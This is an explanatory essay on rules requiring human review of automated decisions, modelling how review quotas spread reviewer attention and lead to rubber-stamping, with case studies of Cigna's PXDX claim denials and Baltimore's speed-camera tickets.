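# Human-Review Targets for Automated Decisions and How They Lead to Rubber-Stamping

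## What a human-review target is and why it invites gaming

A human-review target is a rule that requires an organisation to have people check decisions that a computer system makes or recommends. Governments and regulators impose such rules on organisations such as welfare agencies, lenders, health insurers and online platforms, in the hope that a person will notice when the system is wrong. Inspectors usually check compliance by counting reviews, and an organisation can raise that count without anyone examining cases more carefully. When reviewers approve decisions as a formality, it is commonly called rubber-stamping.

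Suppose a woman applies to a welfare office for help with her rent. Software compares the income on her form with payroll records, finds a figure above the limit and recommends refusal, with a short reason code. The law does not let the office refuse her on the software's output alone, so the case goes into a clerk's queue. The clerk opens it and sees her name, the recommendation, the reason code and a button marked "approve". When he presses the button, the software sends the refusal letter and stores a line with the case number, his user name, the time and the outcome. That line is the recorded review, and it looks the same whether he spent twenty minutes comparing the payroll records with her form or read neither. If the income belonged to someone else with the same name, he had a chance of finding out only if he made the comparison.

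SB 1248, a bill from the California Legislature's 2025–26 session, would prohibit state agencies from denying someone a benefit or a licence solely on the basis of an automated output, except where federal or state law expressly allows it. Agencies automate largely to save staff time. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, for example, says in its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* that automation helps it cope with rising demand for welfare support and frees staff to talk with clients about work. Required reviews use up some of that time, which is one reason to expect pressure to do them quickly.

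### The review rate

The review rate is the share of automated decisions that, according to the record, a person reviewed:

review rate = recorded human reviews ÷ automated decisions

If the software produces 1,000 refusals in a month and the log holds 800 human reviews of them, the review rate is 80%. The number of reviews depends on whether opening a file counts as a review or the reviewer must also look at the documents behind it, and on whether one click that approves fifty cases counts as one review or fifty. The number of decisions depends on whether the total includes only refusals or also reductions, approvals and decisions to investigate, and on whether a risk score counts as a decision if a clerk only uses it to sort the queue. The organisation that has to meet the target often settles these questions itself when it designs the log.

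The review rate also does not measure whether reviews find anything. The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, is slightly more informative. But an override rate of zero could mean either that the software made no errors or that the reviewers were not paying attention. Telling these apart requires the catch rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct.

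### Four kinds of rule

The most direct kind of rule sets a minimum share of cases that people must review. US regulations on cervical screening require a recheck of at least 10% of the smears that a first reader has called negative, although that first reader is a person, not an automated system.

A staffing ratio ties the number of reviewers to the workload, as Chinese rules do for moderators at online platforms. The ratio limits how much careful review is possible but does not guarantee any. If it provides one reviewer for every 2,000 items a day, and a careful reviewer can check 200, at most 10% of the items can get careful review.

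A deadline requires a person to review a case within a set time. For example, large platforms committed to the European Commission that they would review most notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. The attention each case gets then depends on volume. If twice as many notices arrive and the staff stays the same, each notice gets half the time.

Shares, ratios and deadlines are volume targets, meaning they require a quantity of review. A sign-off rule requires a person to approve every decision of a given kind, which is in effect a review rate of 100%. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has such a rule for federal decisions with a high or very high impact: "the final decision must be made by a human".

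Explicit percentage targets are rare, and most of the evidence on how organisations meet review requirements comes from sign-off rules. Any conclusion about percentage targets is therefore partly an extrapolation, though a reasonable one where both kinds of requirement are recorded with the same clicks. One difference is that a 10% target, unlike a sign-off rule, can leave reviewers free to pick the doubtful cases.

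### How common such rules are

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies from around the world. They included 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Lawmakers from Kenya to Québec had proposed or enacted similar rules. Green found the policies by searching recent legislation, academic literature, news stories and vendors' documents, so the 41 are not a complete count and do not show what share of government algorithms fall under a review rule.

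Twenty of the policies restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. The best-known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Although Article 22 does not require human review, on a literal reading a decision is no longer restricted once a person is added to the process, so an organisation that wants to avoid the restriction has a reason to adopt its own sign-off rule. Green points out that the easiest way to do this is to add someone who approves whatever the system recommends.

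Another fourteen policies stress that officials can still depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input to close the loophole. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, for example, warns that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human only rubber-stamps it. These seven policies suggest that reviewers need to have the authority to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and routinely weigh other information. None provides a standard that an inspector could use to tell whether a review was meaningful.

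One of Green's two conclusions is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. This is partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. London police officers who used live facial recognition, for instance, judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, often override a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which has raised detention rates. But Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

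Green also concludes that if reviewers cannot correct a faulty system, requiring review makes the system look safer than it is and lets vendors and agencies shift blame to the clerks who review its decisions. This argument is weaker where reviewers do catch errors, so it is worth knowing what share they catch. Green proposes that agencies publicly justify an algorithm and get approval for it before using it.

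Legislators have kept writing review rules since his survey. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to state frameworks in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana.

### Why legislators and researchers want the number

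The review rate appeals to legislators because it is easy to audit. An inspector needs only the log and a calculator, and doesn't have to work out whether the woman in the example was entitled to help with her rent. The catch rate is much harder to audit because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. An inspector could add cases with a known wrong output to the queue (planted errors), or have another official decide the same case without seeing the system's recommendation (a blind second decision). Both methods take up staff time, which the agency automated to save. According to Spatola, current policy discussion mostly stays with questions that are easier to check, such as whether an agency disclosed its system and whether a human can technically intervene.

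Some researchers who study the risks of AI have a different use for such numbers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their institutions little by little, without any sudden takeover by machines, and that the loss could become irreversible. In their view, economies and states serve human interests fairly well because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human labour and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. AI that does the work better and more cheaply would remove that need and weaken people's ability to steer. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

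Kulveit and colleagues therefore want measures of human influence, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. The review rate is not on their list, but it looks like a natural counterpart for public administration, since it is supposed to show how many official decisions still involve a person.

Their own argument gives reason to distrust it. They expect that AI decisions in government may become too complex for meaningful human review, or that reviewers will rely on more AI. They list mandatory human oversight as a possible remedy, but regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If they are right, a country could record a review rate near 100% while its officials had very little influence over outcomes, and people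 trying to track that influence would not see its decline in the figure.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one, and points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption. Knowing what reviewers actually do matters even if that assumption is wrong, because people who are wrongly refused a benefit are harmed either way.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

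Two observations from the 1970s help explain why a count of reviews becomes unreliable once a rule depends on it. The American psychologist Donald Campbell published one of them, now called Campbell's law, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), after presenting a version of the paper in 1974. The law says that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

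One of Campbell's examples is the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, which some American cities used to judge their police. Officers kept the denominator small by leaving complaints unrecorded or waiting to record them until they had solved the crime. Burglars increased the numerator by confessing to extra unsolved burglaries in exchange for lighter sentences, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. A closer parallel to the welfare clerk is an employment office where managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, which made the interviews quick and ineffective. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

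The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, made the other observation at a conference in Sydney in 1975, and it is printed in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, and they usually chose the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart's law, as worded in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog. The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes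 from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, as Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry.

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe different problems, though people often treat them as one. Goodhart's law is about a correlation, which can fail even if nobody cheats. Suppose that welfare offices with more reviews used to make fewer wrong refusals because their clerks chose to open the cases that looked odd. A legislator notices the pattern and requires review of every case. Clerks must now also review cases they saw no reason to open, in the same working hours, and the correlation weakens. Campbell's law is about what people do under pressure. It predicts that clerks will log reviews in name only and organize their working day around clearing the queue.

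Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, makes a related distinction between choosing a measure close to the real goal and stopping people from exploiting the gap that remains. The review rate is a poor match for the real goal even before anyone tries to game it.

As for the gaming, Hennessy and Goodhart give a simple model of how much to expect. A person can inflate a measured quantity by an amount *a*. This raises the person's score by *βa*, where *β* is the weight of that quantity in the score. In the simplest version, it costs the person *ca*²/2, where *c* reflects how hard the quantity is to fake. The gain minus the cost is largest at

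*a* = *β*/*c*

so people fake more when the measure carries more weight and less when faking is expensive. The model concerns predictions such as credit scores, and applying it to human review is only an analogy. Still, the analogy is uncomfortable. A sign-off rule makes *β* large, because the organisation may not act at all without a recorded review, and *c* is the cost of a click.

Goodhart observes in *Goodhart's law* that authorities that set a target often want to show success themselves, and may not object when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result.

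### Three ways to report full review

An organisation can inflate its review rate by doing token reviews, overcounting them or changing definitions. Suppose the welfare office with 1,000 refusals a month comes under a sign-off rule. A proper examination takes 15 minutes, and the clerks have 50 hours a month for it, enough for 200 cases. If 5% of the refusals are wrong, the errors are spread evenly, and a proper examination always finds them, the clerks will catch about 10 of the 50 errors, or 20%.

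| What the office does with the other 800 refusals | Recorded reviews | Decisions counted | Review rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out of the review log | 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 10 of 50 |
| Has clerks approve them unread (token reviews) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 10 of 50 |
| Lets software close them under clerks' names (inflated count) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 10 of 50 |
| Reclassifies them as routine checks (changed definition) | 200 | 200 | 100% | 10 of 50 |

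A token review is a recorded review in which a person took part but did not examine the case enough to find an error, perhaps for lack of time. A clerk who reads the whole file and then follows the system out of automation bias has not given a token review, although the applicant may end up no better off. An inflated count is a false record because it includes reviews in which no person took part. If the definition changes instead, every log entry can be true, and the change may even be lawful.

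Each of the three ways of gaming the target also takes different evidence to detect. Approvals a few seconds apart suggest token reviews. To expose an inflated count, an auditor needs the software's records of what triggered each entry, because the log shows only a clerk's name. A changed definition leaves no trace in the log, because the missing cases were never in it. An auditor has to compare the wording of the rule, or the office's reading of it, before and after the change.

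## How a review quota spreads limited attention

The welfare office in the last table gave each refusal either a full 15-minute examination or none. Clerks can instead divide their time evenly and give every case a short look. Whether that catches more errors depends on how much a reviewer can find in the first minute or two. A simple model with invented numbers makes this precise.

The time available for each case is

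time per case = total reviewer time ÷ (review rate × number of decisions)

An agency that raises its review rate from 25% to 100% without hiring anyone therefore leaves each case with a quarter of the time.

Suppose a reviewer needs 90 seconds to open a file and read it, and cannot find an error before then. After *t* seconds on a case that contains an error,

chance of catching it = 1 − exp(−(*t* − 90)/300)

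and the chance is zero if *t* is 90 or less. In this formula an error takes 300 seconds of searching to find on average. After five minutes of searching the reviewer has a 63% chance of having found it, and after ten minutes 86%.

The shape of this curve comes from research on visual inspection. Kee (2017), in *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models to Evaluate Accuracy and Speed*, gives a 1960 version for a searcher who doesn't remember where she has already looked, so every glance has the same chance of success. In the 1970s Drury and Spitz, who studied the inspection of sheet materials, developed equations that account separately for time the inspector doesn't spend searching. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, tested this model on 416 airport screeners who each judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. The model explained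 about 80% of the variation on average. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies the exponential part to people who check drafts written by AI. His worked example also uses an average of five minutes.

These sources support the shape of the curve better than they support its numbers. The screeners spent seconds on each bag, and researchers originally interpreted the non-search time as time spent deciding, not reading. Ghylin and colleagues also allow for threats that an inspector would miss no matter how long she looked, because the image does not show enough. The model here leaves out such errors, which makes long reviews look somewhat better than they are.

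### One million decisions and 30,000 hours

Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 automated decisions a year, and 20,000 of them (2%) are wrong. It pays for 30,000 hours of review and picks the cases at random.

| Review rate | Time per case | Chance of catching an error in a reviewed case | Errors caught | Errors caught if reading took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 108 seconds | 6% | 1,165 | 6,046 |
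| 36% | 300 seconds | 50% | 3,625 | 4,551 |
| 10% | 1,080 seconds | 96% | 1,926 | 1,945 |

If reviewers must sign off on every case, they spend 25,000 of their 30,000 hours reading files, which leaves 18 seconds per case to look for a mistake. If they review 36% of the cases, reading takes 9,000 hours and they catch three times as many errors. At 10%, they find nearly every error in the files they open, but those files contain only 2,000 of the 20,000 errors. In this example, reviewers catch the most errors when they review between 36% and 37% of cases.

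If the software wrongly refuses someone, a reviewer has about a 6% chance of catching the mistake when the agency reviews every case, and an 18% chance when it reviews a random 36% of cases. The 18% already accounts for the risk that nobody opens that person's file. A sign-off rule can still seem fairer because a person looks at everyone's case.

Without the 90 seconds of reading (last column), full review is the best policy, because a reviewer is more likely to find an error in the first minute of searching a new file than in the sixth minute of searching an old one. A high quota does harm in this model only because every case takes a fixed amount of time to read. With these numbers, reviewing only some of the cases becomes the better policy once reading takes more than about 16 seconds. A sign-off rule is therefore easier to defend for photographs that a reviewer can take in at a glance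 than for benefit files.

### A constant review rate with falling error detection

Now suppose the agency doubles its decisions to 2,000,000 and keeps the same staff. Each case gets 54 seconds, so nobody finishes reading a file and the reviewers catch none of the 40,000 errors, even though the review rate is still 100%. If decisions rise by only 10% instead, the number of errors caught falls by about half, to 592, and with a 20% rise it reaches zero.

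The review rate would stay flat, so anyone tracking it might conclude that people had as much control as before. Overrides would disappear, which the agency could present as a sign that the software had improved. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes this problem with two expressions. If *V* is the number of outputs, *p* the share that are wrong and *d* the chance that a reviewer detects an error, the institution sees *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*). In the example, the errors it sees fall from 1,165 to zero while the errors it misses rise from 18,835 to 40,000.

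Naito argues that review is substantive only while the total time needed to review the outputs stays within the reviewers' capacity. If the workload grows 30% a year, hiring enough reviewers to double an otherwise fixed capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito calls the capacity constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to institutions where anyone can submit material, such as patent offices and courts. A welfare agency has a more limited caseload, but it can still add to its reviewers' work by automating more kinds of decisions.

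*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, calls the overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can be present unnoticed long before an error gets through. To detect it, an inspector needs at least the review rate, the number of decisions and the reviewers' hours. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, proposes tracking the median review time and the length of the queue. Queue length alone could mislead, because clerks who approve cases without reading them keep the queue short.

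Patent examination offers evidence that real reviewers respond to lost time in this way. US examiners have to examine every application, so their review rate is in effect always 100%, but some promotions reduce the hours they get for each one. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. As the time per application fell by roughly half, grant rates rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, after controlling for years of experience. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions. When examiners had less time, the inventions they approved were less likely to also receive patents in Europe and Japan, which suggests that many of the extra grants were mistakes.

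A US patent examiner must grant an application unless she can state a reason to refuse it, so a rushed examiner ends up granting it, much as a rushed clerk ends up approving an automated decision. The comparison is limited because examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application and the study did not concern algorithmic recommendations.

### What the quota rewards

So far the reviewers have searched for errors in whatever time they had. A quota can also give them a reason not to search.

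Lijo calculates how long a checker should search for an error if she takes into account the full consequences of missing it. In his example, an error takes ten minutes to fix if the checker finds it and ten hours if she doesn't. With 2% of outputs wrong, his formula gives about 4.3 minutes of searching, compared with the 18 seconds available under full review. A clerk who only wants to save time and bears none of the consequences of a missed error would not search at all.

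Performance ratings can make this worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. In one example, a client can check whether a building contractor finishes on time but cannot measure the contractor's attention to detail. The client offers a flat wage plus a bonus tied to the measured task. An hour of work is equally tiring on either task, and the contractor is happy to work a certain number of hours without a bonus.

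A worker paid a flat wage does not mind how he divides his hours between speed and detail, so he will follow the client's wishes. Any bonus for finishing on time makes an hour spent on speed worth more to him than an hour spent on detail, so he stops attending to detail altogether. If the job is worthless without that attention, the client does best to offer no bonus.

The welfare clerk is measured on how many cases she closes, not on how well she examines them. On a flat wage, she may well examine files because her manager asks her to or because she cares about the applicants. Once her rating depends on the number of cases she closes, time spent examining them lowers her rating. The same applies to the agency if a regulator checks its review rate but not how many hours of review it pays for.

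The unmeasured task collapses completely only if the two tasks compete for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that make each other easier, where rewarding the measured task can increase effort on both. Opening a file makes it easier to examine, so a quota could help where clerks have time to spare. It is less likely to help in an office where they have 108 seconds per case.

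Paying clerks for correct decisions instead gives them less reason to check as the software improves. When the software is right 98% of the time, a clerk who approves everything is also right 98% of the time, and perfect checking would add only two percentage points. If the software's error rate falls to 0.2%, the bonus for each correct decision has to be about ten times larger to motivate the same effort. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment rule that depends only on observed accuracy, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the system's errors become rarer. They propose paying a bonus for catching planted errors, whose frequency the employer controls.

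### Gaming in English health care

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected evidence on how managers in the English National Health Service responded to targets. From 2001 the government published star ratings for hospitals and other health organisations based on about 50 targets, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Several of these were volume targets, which required staff to deal with a certain share of cases within a deadline, though none concerned automated decisions.

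Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit, which is similar to inflating a count. Managers also changed definitions. To meet a 12-hour limit on emergency patients' wait for a bed, they put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

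A case at a major hospital fits the multitask model best. The hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and probably more.

The targets also seem to have brought real improvements. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, and the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. But in 2004–05, when official figures put 96% of patients within the four-hour limit, only 77% of surveyed patients reported a stay within it. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was genuine. In the studies they cite, between 7%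 and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Similarly, a rising review rate may well include some additional careful reviews, but the rate does not show how many.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the agency chooses cases at random, but clerks or software can often tell which cases are doubtful. If the most doubtful 10% of cases contained half of all errors, reviewing only those would catch about 9,630 errors instead of 1,926.

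A field experiment with an environmental regulator in India suggests how much such selection can matter. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) raised inspections to the prescribed minimum at a random set of factories. These factories became more than twice as likely to be inspected, yet the regulator found no more extreme polluters than before. In the version published in 2018, they estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

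Using software to target human checks does not always save much effort. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tests a method that directs checks to the tasks where they improve an estimate most. The method needed up to 22.7% fewer checks than spreading them evenly in simulations, but only 4.5% fewer in a real survey. A system that assigns high confidence to wrong answers could also steer reviewers away from its worst mistakes.

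The model also holds the error rate at 2%, regardless of how many decisions are reviewed. In practice, the prospect of review might lead a vendor to test its software more carefully or discourage applicants from giving false information. This would favor a high review rate, provided that people expect reviewers to find problems. In the Indian experiment, however, factories that faced more inspections improved their compliance only slightly.

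Finally, reviewers may improve with practice. If practice halved both the reading time and the average search time, full review under the sign-off rule would catch about 6,860 errors, compared with about 5,880 for a 36% review. Ghylin and colleagues found that trained screeners detected bombs much more accurately than untrained ones and took 5.7 seconds to identify one correctly, compared with 9.1. But the trained screeners had completed an average of 88 practice sessions on a program that adapted to each person. A clerk who approves a wrong refusal may never find out that it was wrong, so she can repeat the mistake for years.

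## Approvals given in seconds

In the model above, clerks who had to sign off on every case had 108 seconds for each. Some reviewers under real sign-off rules have spent far less. Doctors at the health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims, and police officers in Baltimore approved a traffic-camera ticket every six to nine seconds. An employee of an American mortgage company signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, which left him less than a minute for each.

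### Cigna's PXDX system

Many US states require an insurer's own doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses to pay it on medical grounds. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use her own judgment. California's regulations, for example, call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation".

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two American news organisations, reported how Cigna handled many of these reviews. Cigna's PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis) list pairs tests and treatments with the illnesses for which Cigna will cover them. Software checks each claim against the list. If the diagnosis does not match, it marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. According to former employees, the medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening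 the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former employee said.

Internal records showed more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, they took Cigna's doctors about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

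Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, explained that the company wanted it because it had been paying for many routine tests without reviewing the claims. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a doctor reviews it, and former executives said that a denial handled this way can cost a few hundred dollars, at least as much as many of those tests.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to add it. Its staff had estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review costs a few hundred dollars, reviewing each of these denials would have cost more than the denial saved.

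The reporters learned about the system from internal documents and former employees. A patient could not easily have learned about it from a denial letter. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one after a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The letter called the $350 test "not medically necessary" and carried a medical director's signature. The test had confirmed the deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records did not show an earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

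Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It gave Becker's a fuller defence for the article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, saying that PXDX pays correctly coded claims automatically and leaves doctors more time for complex reviews. It added that the process takes place after patients receive care, and that a denial does not cost them extra if they use in-network providers.

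The first part of this defence concerns claims that match the list, but the dispute is about those that don't. It also fits the nerve test badly, because Cigna was already paying for every one of those tests without review before 2014, so adding the test to the list could not have sped up payment much. Muney's own defence is stronger. He said the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that having doctors read each one would add expense without making medicine more efficient. That could be true of many of the claims, but it is an argument for changing the sign-off rule.

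### Time targets for Cigna's doctors

Cigna also measured how quickly its medical directors handled more serious cases, such as requests to approve surgery or expensive drugs in advance. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly spreadsheet the company shared with more than 70 of its doctors. In these cases a nurse, not software, recommended denial, but the doctor's signature served the same legal purpose.

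Each type of case had a "handle time": four minutes for an advance approval, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for a decision about a hospital discharge. The spreadsheet also gave each doctor a score. Rucker and Armstrong worked out a formula that exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors:

score = (number of cases × handle time, added up over all types of case) ÷ hours worked

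A doctor who handles only advance approvals and takes four minutes on each scores 100%. If she takes eight minutes on each, she scores 50%. The formula does not account for whether her decisions were right.

Debby Day, who worked at Cigna for more than 16 years, read patients' records and looked up studies before she denied a claim, and her score was among the lowest. She found that nurses had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's, and had recommended denying a neck scan for a patient whose injury was to the hip. In October 2020 Cigna put her on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%. With a four-minute handle time, that meant averaging no more than about 5 minutes and 43 seconds per case. She said some colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording and moving on, which people at the company called "click and close". She asked how often appeals overturned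 medical directors' decisions, but nobody would tell her.

This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem. Day's manager wrote to her in 2019 that case volume was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

Cigna disputes most of this account. It called Day a "disgruntled former employee", denied that it tied pay to handle times or denials, and said the handle times were averages and the spreadsheet was mainly for planning staffing. It also said the reporters' copy and formula might be inaccurate, but did not say where. It acknowledged that managers might use the figure to talk to a doctor who was far out of line with her peers. The company also argued that pressure to be fast would favour approvals, since a denial takes more work. Day and another former medical director said it favoured denials, because nurses had already drafted the reasons for them.

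### The Cigna lawsuits and new state laws

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse its doctors of using PXDX to deny thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Cigna argued that the plaintiffs had not shown any breach of their insurance plans.

One early dispute was over whether PXDX had handled the plaintiffs' claims. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that patients always receive a separate letter after a PXDX denial, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter on file. Because the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that these three could not sue over the use of PXDX. According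 to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), the court also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the denied benefits themselves, but it let them amend these claims and allowed the rest of the suit to go ahead.

Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the proposed schedule, the parties would argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the suit can cover other patients, and the trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. The central question, whether a batch signature counts as a doctor's review, is still open. Rucker and Armstrong report that a congressional committee and the US Department of Labor also began inquiries into PXDX.

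Some states have written more detailed rules. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

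The plaintiffs in the Cigna case argue that California law already required a competent physician to make these decisions. SB 1120 adds a list of what the physician must consider, which makes it much harder to defend signing off without opening the file. But it sets no minimum review time and does not require testing whether reviewers catch errors, so a doctor who opens the file and then closes it could still leave a record that looks compliant. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan, and such plans cover most Americans who get health insurance through work.

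### Baltimore's traffic cameras

The Maryland Code section *Citations based on speed monitoring systems* (2013) required a speed-camera ticket to include a police officer's signed statement, "based on inspection of recorded images", that the vehicle was breaking the law. Red-light tickets in Baltimore carried a similar sworn statement. A contractor ran the cameras, checked the images and sent possible violations to the police for approval.

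In early 2011 a retired Baltimore police officer saw that an acquaintance's red-light ticket named a former colleague of his, James Fowler, as the reviewing officer. The ticket was for a violation on 12 January, but Fowler had died in a car accident the previous September. About 2,000 tickets may have carried his signature, according to WBAL-TV's *Dead Baltimore Officer 'Signed' Citations* (2011). The police blamed a computer glitch at the contractor. They said that officers did not approve tickets in bulk, that only the drivers' copies carried the wrong name, and that internal copies showed the actual reviewer.

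If the police were right, living officers may have examined all 2,000 tickets properly. The episode is still a problem for the sign-off rule, because software printed the signature on the driver's copy and could do so whether or not the named officer had looked at anything. A driver who received such a ticket could not tell whether the named officer had reviewed it unless he happened to know the officer.

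A ticket from 2012 is better evidence of poor review. Daniel Doty, a lawyer, was fined $40 for driving at 38 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour zone. WKAR's *Speed Camera Nabs Car Sitting At Red Light* describes the ticket's video, which showed his car stopped at a red light with its brake lights on. An officer had to swear that the car was going at least 12 miles per hour over the limit, but anyone who watched the video could have seen that it was not moving. The police would not name the officer. Their spokesman said the department "finds any error unacceptable", but also that one officer could review as many as 1,200 tickets in a day, according to Raw Story's *Baltimore man gets speed camera ticket for going 0 mph* (2012). The city dropped the ticket before Doty could argue his case, and a judge refused to award him costs, according to the ABA Journal's *City Dismisses $40 Speeding Ticket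 re Litigator's Motionless Car*.

Reviewing 1,200 tickets in an eight-hour day would allow 24 seconds for each, but the officers probably took less. In 2014, the city's inspector general found that the contractors sent about 2,500 tickets a day and that two officers spent around three hours a day on them, or roughly nine seconds per ticket. *Baltimore, Maryland Inspector General Blasts Lack Of Camera Oversight* reports that the inspector general called this inadequate. A city council committee later put the time at six to nine seconds and said the officers did this work on overtime, after shifts of eight to ten hours, according to *Report Finds Incompetence Doomed City Speed Camera Program* (Burns, 2015).

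In nine seconds, a reviewer may notice that a car is standing still but hardly has time to check its speed. Two Baltimore Sun reporters, Scott Calvert and Luke Broadwater, checked speeds by measuring how far a car had moved between two photographs and dividing the distance by the time between them. A car travelling at 38 miles per hour covers about 28 feet in half a second. Their method, described in IRE's *Behind the Story*, exposed numerous wrong tickets. The officers had the same photographs and time stamps. Broadwater guessed that the officers "just assumed they were going to be accurate", which would make automation bias part of the explanation, along with haste.

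In January 2014 the Sun also obtained an unpublished audit that put the error rate at more than 10%. The Baltimore Mayor's Office called the audit inconclusive in its *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014) and said that the city had already shut down the cameras, cancelled wrong tickets and given refunds. If the audit was roughly right, many errors got past the officers' review. The audit's error rate isn't enough to calculate the share of wrong tickets the officers caught, because that also requires the number they stopped.

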